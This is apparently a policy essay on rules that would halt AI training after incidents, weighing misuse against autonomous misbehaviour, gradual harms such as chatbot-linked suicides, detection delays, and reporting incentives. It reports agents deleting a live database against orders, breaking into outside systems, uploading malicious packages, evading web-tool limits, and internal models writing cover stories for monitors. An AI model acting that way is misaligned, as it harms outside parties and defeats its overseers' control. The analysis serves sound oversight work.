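The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker uses a language model to classify news reports that people submit to the AI Incident Database. The repository reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but calls the patterns only "indicative". The mix of incidents can differ greatly between datasets. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 329 of the tracker's 426 malicious incidents across all years, and very few of the recent malicious incidents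 were cyberattacks. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents built from news stories, fraud and manipulation make up only about 12% of the total.

The 57% figure is a poor argument for halting development after misuse. Most of these incidents were scams, such as fake videos of celebrities promoting investments, which would fall far below any severity threshold that lawmakers have considered. Many would also be impossible to attribute to a developer. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, partly because news stories about a scam name the platform that carried it but not the tool used to make it.

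The other 43% were not acts of autonomous misbehavior either. Many were ordinary failures in which a system did its job poorly. Incidents involving agents are a better place to look for autonomous misbehavior, and the proportions there are quite different. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 199 incidents in which an agent's own choice of action caused the harm or let an attacker succeed. Of the 72 that did harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. Across the full set, 13 of the incidents from 2025 had no attacker, compared with 77 of those from January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker increased much less over the same periods, from 50 to 59.

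However, Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent's owner was malicious, which removes much of what counts as misuse here, so their figures cannot show that autonomous misbehavior is more common than misuse. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts also reflect heavier use and more reporting, so the rise does not show that agents became more dangerous.

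### When people and models share the fault

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. This was autonomous misbehavior because the agent chose a harmful means to the customer's harmless goal. But someone had set up the agent's development work to share a database with the live site.

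Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline to see how much the setup mattered. While fixing a small bug, current models ran the software's tests, which wiped the live records in about half the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the models wiped nothing in any of 15 sessions. The setup also mattered in a rebuilt version of an OpenAI agent's entry into Australian government health portals, an incident that led to an official investigation in September 2026. Models used a saved login to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 comparison sessions without the hazard.

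In these reconstructions, the agents look more careless than defiant. Across the whole set, a warning that named the hazard reduced harm for all five models tested and cut one model's rate to 2%. If a line of text prevents most of the damage, halting training across the industry to prevent it would be disproportionate. A rule limited to autonomous acts might therefore also require that the agent either knew the action was forbidden or worked around a barrier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would easily meet that condition. The Replit agent might too, because its customer had told it to change nothing.

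Incidents in tests with safeguards removed are harder to classify as misuse or misbehavior. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, so the people who switched them off could be blamed, but they did not ask for an attack on another company. A developer that removes a safeguard is partly responsible for the resulting harm, though causing that harm can still be the model's choice.

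Developers may also change their minds about such cases. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that on July 30, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup for its own models' unauthorized actions during tests, describing them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It did so partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased and revised its explanation. Nobody disputed which models had acted, but a board with 30 days to decide could have ruled before the explanation changed.

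### Three rules applied to the same events

A rule could count both kinds of harm, count only autonomous acts, or count both but require a different halt for each. Under the third rule, misuse would stop public access to the misused model and the release of any model at least as capable, while autonomous misbehavior would stop training and internal use. The table treats every event as severe enough to qualify and every model involved as known to investigators. The severity assumption is generous, since none of the real events came close to 50 deaths.

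| Event | Count both | Count only autonomous acts | Count both, with different halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee orders the fatal drug (invented) | Training stops | No halt | Access and releases stop |
| Agent switches the drug unprompted (invented) | Training stops | Training stops | Training stops |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Training stops | No halt | Access and releases stop |
| Grok's sexualized images, 2026 | Training stops | No halt | Access and releases stop |
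| Replit deletion, 2025 | Training stops | Training stops, unless carelessness is exempt | Training stops, unless carelessness is exempt |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Training stops | Training stops, unless the board blames the test setup | Training stops, unless the board blames the test setup |

If both misuse and autonomous misbehavior can trigger a halt, nobody needs to settle whose fault the harm was before acting. But this rule would have stopped training after the Grok images, when switching off an image tool would have protected the victims sooner.

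Counting only autonomous acts avoids that mistake but makes a worse one, because every developer could carry on training and releasing models the day after a terrorist killed thousands of people with a model's help. A government would struggle to defend this to the victims' families. The rule would also give every developer a reason to look for a person to blame when its model misbehaved. xAI's claim that an unauthorized change caused Grok's "white genocide" posts may well have been true, but other developers could look for similar explanations to avoid a halt.

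Using different halts for different types of incident would fit the response more closely to the danger. Stopping releases would keep a more capable model out of criminals' hands while its developer improved the safeguards, and a ban on publishing weights would be especially valuable because published weights cannot be recalled. But if developers kept training during a long ban on releases, they would build up stronger models that outsiders could not examine and that thieves might steal, so a misuse halt that lasted more than a few months might have to cover training as well.

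The conditions for resuming would also differ. Finke notes that countries jointly limiting AI would need to agree on their reasons, and lists autonomous AI and catastrophic misuse among the possible ones. After misuse, a board could let releases resume once independent testers had tried the criminal's method and found that it no longer worked. After autonomous misbehavior, it would need evidence that the developer had found and fixed the cause, which is much harder to get.

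The board may not know at first whether it is dealing with misuse or autonomous misbehavior. Someone who sees only the attack on a company's network cannot tell whether a criminal directed the agent or the agent escaped from a test. Hugging Face could not tell at first when this happened to it in July. A provisional halt could therefore cover both training and releases at the developer concerned until the board knew which part to lift.

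## Harms that build up gradually

Rules written for discrete events depend on someone noticing the harm, dating it and reporting it. When harm is spread across many people or builds up over years, there may be no event to report. In the invented hospital case, the safety board opens its inquiry because twelve patients die in one weekend. If ordering agents had instead caused one extra death a year at each of a thousand hospitals, far more people would have died, but no hospital would have noticed anything unusual. California's 50-casualty threshold applies to a single incident, so a thousand separate deaths would not meet it.

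### Accumulative catastrophe and gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think gradual harm could end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

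Kasirzadeh describes a hypothetical 2040 in which AI has flooded public debate with fakes and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and countries busy with their own crises cannot organize a response. A society without the earlier damage might have survived the attack. A halt triggered by an incident would begin only with the blackouts, when stopping the training of new models could no longer repair the damage.

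Kasirzadeh herself raises the objection that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity calls for better monitoring, by a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data. That is a reasonable research program, but a halt rule would need critical thresholds, and she leaves open where they lie.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments pay attention to people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over more of the economy, culture and administration, institutions could slowly stop serving human interests, even if no AI system is hostile and no single advance is transformative. This process might never produce an incident that would trigger a halt.

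In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organize resistance, which can slow a technology or change its course. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. But resistance is easiest to organize when there are identifiable victims, and people may not resist a long series of changes that each seem convenient.

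### Suicides and delusions linked to chatbots

Chatbots' effects on mental health are a more immediate example, and the harm tends to be gradual even in one person. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Another family has sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over a teenager's suicide. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up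 at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints in a single week of October.

These are allegations, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. A California court has grouped several of the cases into one proceeding.

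OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. OpenAI warns that its detection system flags some harmless conversations and that the estimates may change materially. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many of these people would have been in distress anyway.

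In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical center. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic episode. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model had a record of flattering users, so it may have contributed, but chatbot use was also growing quickly, and more than half of the study period came after the release.

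The true number could be much higher, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Østergaard, who worked on a similar Danish study, called its cases "the tip of the iceberg", according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. The Danish researchers acknowledged that the patients might have deteriorated even without a chatbot.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports collected by a support group from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Raters found delusions in 102 reports, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described suicides. Because people chose to report and nobody verified their accounts, Morrin and colleagues treat the results as an early signal rather than evidence of cause or of how common the harm is.

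Other evidence suggests that chatbots can help. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a pilot by the developer Slingshot AI, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot designed for mental health. Their depression and anxiety fell substantially within ten weeks. The pilot had no control group, and people who seek help when they feel especially bad often improve anyway. Still, chatbots could plausibly harm some users while helping others.

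Companies responded by changing their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later added a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to alert. It also retrained its default model, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI estimates that the retraining cut the rate of inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. However, outside research is less reassuring. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to direct users to help.

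### Nine hundred deaths without a provable case

Suppose that a billion people use chatbots and that, without chatbots, 9 in every 100,000 of them, or 90,000 people, would die by suicide each year. If chatbots raise that rate by 1%, another 900 people die each year, which is eighteen times a 50-death threshold. Yet investigators who examined the deaths one by one might be unable to prove that a chatbot caused any of them.

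In epidemiology, the relative risk is the rate of harm with an exposure divided by the rate the same people would have had without it. This is the ratio R from the studies of biology novices, and here it is 1.01. The formula from those studies, (R − 1)/R, gives the attributable fraction, the share of deaths among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure. If chatbots never prevent a suicide, that share is about 1%.

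Nearly every case would therefore fail a standard of "more likely than not". Chat logs might make a few cases much stronger, but most of the 900 deaths would look like the other 90,000.

Researchers usually establish such an effect with a randomized trial, in which people are randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not. The last column of this table shows how large a one-year trial must be to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard.

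| Relative risk | Extra deaths a year among a billion users | Attributable fraction | People needed in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 900 | 1% | About 1.75 billion |
| 1.1 | 9,000 | 9% | About 18 million |
| 2 | 90,000 | 50% | About 260,000 |

Researchers therefore have to rely on records of what people already do, and confounders can distort the results. A confounder affects both the exposure and the harm, which creates a misleading link between them. Loneliness could be one, because lonely people may use chatbots more and are also at greater risk of suicide. Suppose the yearly suicide rate is 45 per 100,000 among very lonely people and 5 per 100,000 among everyone else. If very lonely people make up 10% of light users and 20% of heavy users, the rates are 9 and 13 per 100,000. Heavy use would seem to raise the risk by 44% even if chatbots had no effect. Researchers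 can adjust for loneliness if they measure it, but a small error in the adjustment could easily shift the estimated risk by more than 1%.

Comparing one year with the next would not solve the problem either. Chance alone would typically move a total of 90,000 deaths by about 300, so an increase of 900 would stand out if nothing else changed. But the number of suicides in the United States fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by about 5% in 2021. A 4% swing among the billion users would be 3,600 deaths, four times the effect investigators were looking for. There were also longer trends before ChatGPT existed. According to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), the American suicide rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, an average of almost 2% a year.

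The 900 deaths are also a net figure. Chatbots might, for example, cause 2,900 suicides and prevent 2,000. A rule would have to specify whether lives saved offset lives lost, and many people would not accept that comforting one teenager excuses a company for the death of another.

### How researchers caught Vioxx

A statistical harm can still lead to a product's withdrawal, as it did with the painkiller Vioxx. American regulators approved the drug in 1999, and its maker, Merck, sold it to millions of people. Many of them were old enough for heart attacks to be fairly common, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect the drug.

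The first clear sign came in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients. It tested whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but about 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

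A later trial of about 2,600 patients did have a placebo group. It tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Of the patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. David Graham, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

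The relative risk in the second trial was about 1.9, which gives an attributable fraction of about 48%. On those figures alone, a patient could not have shown that Vioxx more likely than not caused their heart attack. Merck withdrew the drug without anyone proving that it had caused a particular patient's heart attack.

Chatbots are harder to study, because a 1% effect is far smaller than a near-doubling of risk and suicide is much rarer than heart disease. But companies could randomly give users different versions of a model and compare signs of distress, which are more common than suicides. Among a million users, about 90 would die by suicide in a year at the rate assumed above, while OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1,500 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. This test could show which version was safer, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

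### Whether a training halt fits

After Merck withdrew Vioxx, regulators examined similar painkillers, and one of them, Bextra, left the market in 2005. Regulators did not stop companies from researching new drugs. Halting frontier training because of chatbot-linked suicides would leave existing chatbots in use, just as closing Merck's laboratories would have left Vioxx on sale.

A halt might keep people on a worse product. In 2025, clinicians compared answers to difficult mental health conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from OpenAI's updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the improvement is large. A halt would need an exception for retraining that makes existing products safer. Developers would use that exception to make other changes too if nobody checked what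 else the retraining changed.

Withdrawing chatbots altogether has its own risks, because some users would have nobody else to talk to at short notice, whereas patients who gave up Vioxx could take another painkiller. Stokel-Walker (2025) notes in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* that demand for mental health services in Britain has risen by 21% since 2016, which helps explain why people turn to chatbots.

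The case for a training halt is stronger for gradual disempowerment, because more capable models could replace people in more roles. During a halt, companies would still keep finding new uses for the models they already had. The halt would give governments time to adapt, but it would not reverse the process.

### Counters, reviews and product remedies

A cumulative counter would add up harm over a fixed period rather than depend on one large event. If it included only proven cases, it would miss most of the 900 deaths. Using estimated deaths would capture them, but the total would then depend more on a product's popularity than on its danger. A chatbot with a billion users would reach 50 extra deaths if it raised the suicide rate by less than 0.06%, an increase too small to measure. A chatbot with 10 million users could raise the rate by 5% and cause only 45 extra deaths. A sensible counter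 would therefore have limits on both the total and the rate per user, and would trigger only when the evidence ruled out a negligible effect.

A periodic review would start on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had reported an incident. California's SB 243, which *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes as the first American law to set safeguards for chatbots, is a small step in this direction. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But a high number could mean that many users were in danger or that the chatbot was good at helping them. Reviewers would learn more if they could link records of chatbot use to hospital and death records, with strict privacy protections.

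Product remedies are the best fit for chatbot-linked suicides and delusions. A regulator could require a warning, restrict children's access or withdraw one version of a model, and weaker evidence would justify these steps because they are much less disruptive than a halt. Courts may act before regulators do. Florida has asked for a ruling that ChatGPT is a "public nuisance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Public nuisance claims suit diffuse harm because they concern damage to the public as a whole. American states have used them against opioid makers, with mixed results.

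Counting deaths or changing one chatbot would do little about gradual disempowerment. A periodic review could at least track measures chosen beforehand, such as workers' share of national income or the share of official decisions that a person can still understand and overturn. If several kept getting worse, the reviewers could recommend slowing frontier development. They would still have to defend that recommendation without a disaster to point to, and against people who blamed the same trends on trade, an aging population or bad government.

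## The delay between training a model and observing its harm

Gradual harms can take years to show up in statistics. Sudden harms are easier to notice, but they can still happen long after the developer trained the model that causes them, and by then the developer has usually trained a better one.

In the invented hospital case, suppose the developer finishes training its model in mid-January. Staff use it inside the company until its release in March, hospitals adopt it over the summer, and the fatal weekend comes in September. The hospital connects the overdoses to the agent within a week, investigators identify the model by mid-October, and the developer reports the deaths within the three days it is allowed. The board uses its full 30 days and orders a halt in mid-November, ten months after training ended, even though no one was slow to act.

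### How long each step takes

Real cases rarely supply dates for the whole chain, but several supply dates for part of it.

| Step | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| End of training to release | GPT-4 | About six months (2022–23) |
| Internal use | Anthropic's "Model 2" | Open-ended; no plan to release it as of August 2026 |
| Release to harm | Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to police | About nine months |
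| Harm to detection | The same false tip | More than two months |
| Harm to detection | The British hacking tests of July 2026 | Three days |
| Harm to attribution | The Hugging Face attack | Nine days |
| Detection to disclosure | Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About two months |
| Attribution to decision | OpenAI's first emergency measures in July 2026 | Same day |

These rows come from different events, so adding them up would not give a typical total. Developers also release models far more often than in 2023, so the first step may be shorter today. Adoption can take almost no time if a product already has users, as when OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update to ChatGPT's existing users. A drug-ordering agent would spread more slowly, because each hospital has to buy and install it.

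### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The incident with the most complete dates did trivial harm. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

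Claude Haiku 4.5 was about nine months old when it sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, based on the October 2025 date of Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. The company told the police on October 7, 2026, and the public on October 9, 83 days after the tip.

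The police were angry that Anthropic took months to tell them its model had submitted a bogus tip (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). They called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. Going by these dates, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and it told the police less than three weeks after finding it.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed that day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

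- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's web tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police confirmed this for their site, but outsiders can check little else because Anthropic's report does not name the organizations.

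Anthropic found these cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. The measure did not apply to training.

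### What the delay costs

Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every d months, and that a halt begins L months after the harmful model finished training. If that model was among the best of its day and progress has been steady, the newest model is now further along by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If L is 6 and d is 4, there has been time for one and a half doublings, so the newest model is about 2.8 times further along.

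The best-known measure of this kind is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model is expected to complete about half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarizes METR's data as of October 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2.7 during a six-month delay, or 2.2 to 3.4 across the confidence interval. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a longer doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

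| Delay (L) | Doubling every 4 months | Every 129 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 7.1 | 3.6 |

Each delay multiplies the gap between the model involved in an incident and the frontier. For the Philadelphia tip, at METR's recent rate, the nine months from the model's release to the event widened the gap by a factor of about 4.4, and the 83 days from the event to its disclosure widened it by another factor of 1.6, for a total of about 7. Instant detection would have removed only the factor of 1.6. The real gap was larger still, because the model, Haiku 4.5, was small and fast rather than one of the best of its day.

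### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon 2.7 times as long does not make a model 2.7 times as dangerous. METR calculates time horizons from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed in length, and agents do worse when the work is messier. The time horizon also does not measure how long an agent can act alone or how inclined a model is to misbehave.

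How much a delay adds to the danger depends on the task. Suppose a break-in would take a human expert 20 hours. A model with a time horizon of 8 hours would usually fail at it, but a model with a horizon 2.7 times as long, about 21 hours, would succeed roughly half the time. If the break-in took an expert only 30 minutes, both models would usually succeed, and the delay would matter much less.

The doubling time is also least certain for the newest models. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it had not measured several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, so cheating inflates the longest horizons.

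Progress also comes in jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, if a model's harm takes three months to observe, the developer will already have replaced the model.

### Models the public has never used

Outsiders seldom know when a model's training ended, so they usually have to measure the delay from its release, which leaves out the time between training and release. Mills reports, citing sources at Anthropic and OpenAI, that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these have been hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

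The sources are anonymous and don't measure the gap, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. The gap therefore probably varies a lot from month to month.

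If companies typically used their best models for three months before releasing them, an apparent delay of six months would be nine, and the growth factor at METR's recent rate would rise from 2.7 to 4.4. Harm seen among the public would come from systems that the developer's staff no longer considered new. A year with few incidents involving public products would therefore be weak evidence that the newest models were safe.

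Mills also describes a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. If that happened, harm from public products would no longer be evidence about frontier models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and the incidents of 2026 support this.

### Harm that comes before release

Models still in testing can also cause harm, as in the Hugging Face attack. The Anthropic models that entered outside systems during hacking tests included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

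The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes what the models did after test instructions wrongly told them they were in an offline simulation. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The research model attacked other organizations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

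The timing of such events is close to ideal for an incident-triggered halt because they concern current models, so L can be near zero and a halt can still prevent the release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the incidents led Anthropic to pause part of its training, although it had said on August 14 that a pause on its most capable models would not be required.

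This advantage disappears if nobody notices the incident. *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*, a page on the little-known technology site 0dev, dates another case to January 2026. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Anthropic missed the case at first and did not include it in its July 30 disclosure. If the date is right, Anthropic took at least six months to find the case, and by then it had already released a successor, Opus 4.7.

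### Finding harm sooner

Developers have more control over detection than over any other step after release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors agents during tests. If an agent tries aggressively to probe or escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

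Such a program can cut detection time from months to seconds, but only for behavior its designers anticipated. It might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be on the internet and filling in a form looks ordinary. Monitoring may also get harder. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is checking it.

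Complete logs let a developer find what its monitors missed. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find its four incidents in hacking tests. If each incident had left traces in just one transcript, a random check of 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of catching any of the four. Developers therefore need to keep all their logs and search them automatically and continuously, because a search that begins after a scandal mostly finds old incidents.

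Reporting deadlines are of limited help because they can start long after the harm occurs. California's Senate Bill 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the invented hospital rule gives them three, but both periods start when the developer learns of the event. In the Philadelphia case, that was more than two months after the tip. Lawmakers could start the reporting period when the harm occurs, which would give developers a strong reason to search their logs but would also punish some that could not reasonably have known.

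Public disclosure depends even more on the companies. In early September, OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Outside testers could spot problems before release if developers gave them access. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic announced an agreement with METR a day later.

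### Which models a late halt should cover

If the Philadelphia tip had been serious enough to trigger a halt, a rule that stopped only the model responsible would have withdrawn a small, year-old model and left everything newer in use. A halt limited to the responsible model achieves less the later it begins, so the hypothetical hospital rule covers every model at least as capable as the one responsible.

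That broader scope is based on a presumption that newer models share the fault, and sometimes there is evidence that they do. After the hacking tests, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Other models trained in similar ways might do the same. But newer models can also be safer. GPT-5, for example, was safer than GPT-4o in mental health conversations.

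A rule could presume that newer models share the fault and let developers rebut this by testing each model many times under the conditions of the incident. If a released model did not repeat the harm, that would be a reason to keep it in use. It would be a weaker reason to resume training, because models can sometimes recognize a test, and a more capable model may cause harm in ways the old one never did.

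Drafters could also lower the severity threshold to allow for the delay. If damage grew in proportion to the time horizon, which is a crude assumption, an incident in which an older model caused 19 deaths would correspond to about 50 deaths from a model six months newer. A drafter who wanted to act before current models could kill 50 people would then set the threshold at 19 deaths.

The rule would still need a way to identify the newer models. Capability is the more relevant test, but METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it does not measure every model. The date training ended is a cruder test that would include some small and harmless models, but if developers had to register that date, a regulator could apply it on the first day of a halt.

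## Why developers might hide or dispute incidents

A developer is often the first to know that its model has harmed someone, and may be the only one. In the invented hospital case, suppose the hospital has blamed the twelve deaths on nursing error, and an engineer at the AI company then finds the drug switch in the agent's logs. The rule gives the company three days to tell the board. The company will probably lose months of training if it reports the switch, but the hospital will go on blaming the nurses if it doesn't.

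### The fine that would make reporting pay

Let H be the cost of the halt to the developer, q the probability that somebody discovers a hidden incident anyway, and F the fine for hiding it. Reporting costs H for certain. Hiding costs nothing if it works and H + F if it fails, so its average cost is q(H + F). Reporting is the cheaper choice when H is no more than q(H + F), which rearranges to

F ≥ H(1 − q)/q

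If a halt would cost a developer $500 million and the chance of discovery is 30%, the fine needed to deter hiding an incident is at least $500 million × 0.7/0.3, or about $1.17 billion. Both inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery | Fine needed if the halt costs $500 million |
|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5 billion |
| 30% | $1.17 billion |
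| 50% | $500 million |
| 90% | $56 million |

The formula leaves out several important factors. Hiding an incident also postpones the halt, which is valuable to a company about to release a model or sell shares. But if the hidden incident is discovered, it can ruin the company's reputation and send executives to court. Many people would also report twelve deaths because it is the right thing to do, regardless of the formula.

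Most existing fines are far too small to deter developers from hiding incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) caps the penalty for failing to report a critical safety incident at $1 million per violation. The amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The last column of the next table rearranges the formula to give the most that reporting could cost a developer before hiding the incident became the better choice.

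| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts | Maximum fine | Highest reporting cost it could outweigh, if q is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Discovery of the incident | $1 million | About $430,000 |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A finding, or facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million | About $430,000, then $1.3 million |
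| EU, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | Awareness that the model was involved | 3% of revenue or €15 million | About 1.3% of annual revenue |

With a $1 million fine and a halt costing $500 million, reporting would be cheaper than hiding an incident only if the chance of discovery were at least 99.8%. The maximum European fine would be large enough to make reporting cheaper for any company with more than about $39 billion in annual revenue, a threshold Google easily exceeds, but regulators rarely impose the maximum.

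None of these laws makes a report trigger a halt, so legislators had no reason to set fines with one in mind. They did consider larger fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, and the California State Assembly's analysis records a similar cut from $10 million. Even a $30 million fine would outweigh reporting costs only up to about $13 million. Adding a halt to these laws without raising the fines would give developers a strong reason to stop reporting.

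### Ways to keep an incident from counting

Hiding an incident outright is risky because it usually means lying to an official. A developer can get much of the same benefit through methods that are legal, or at least harder to prove.

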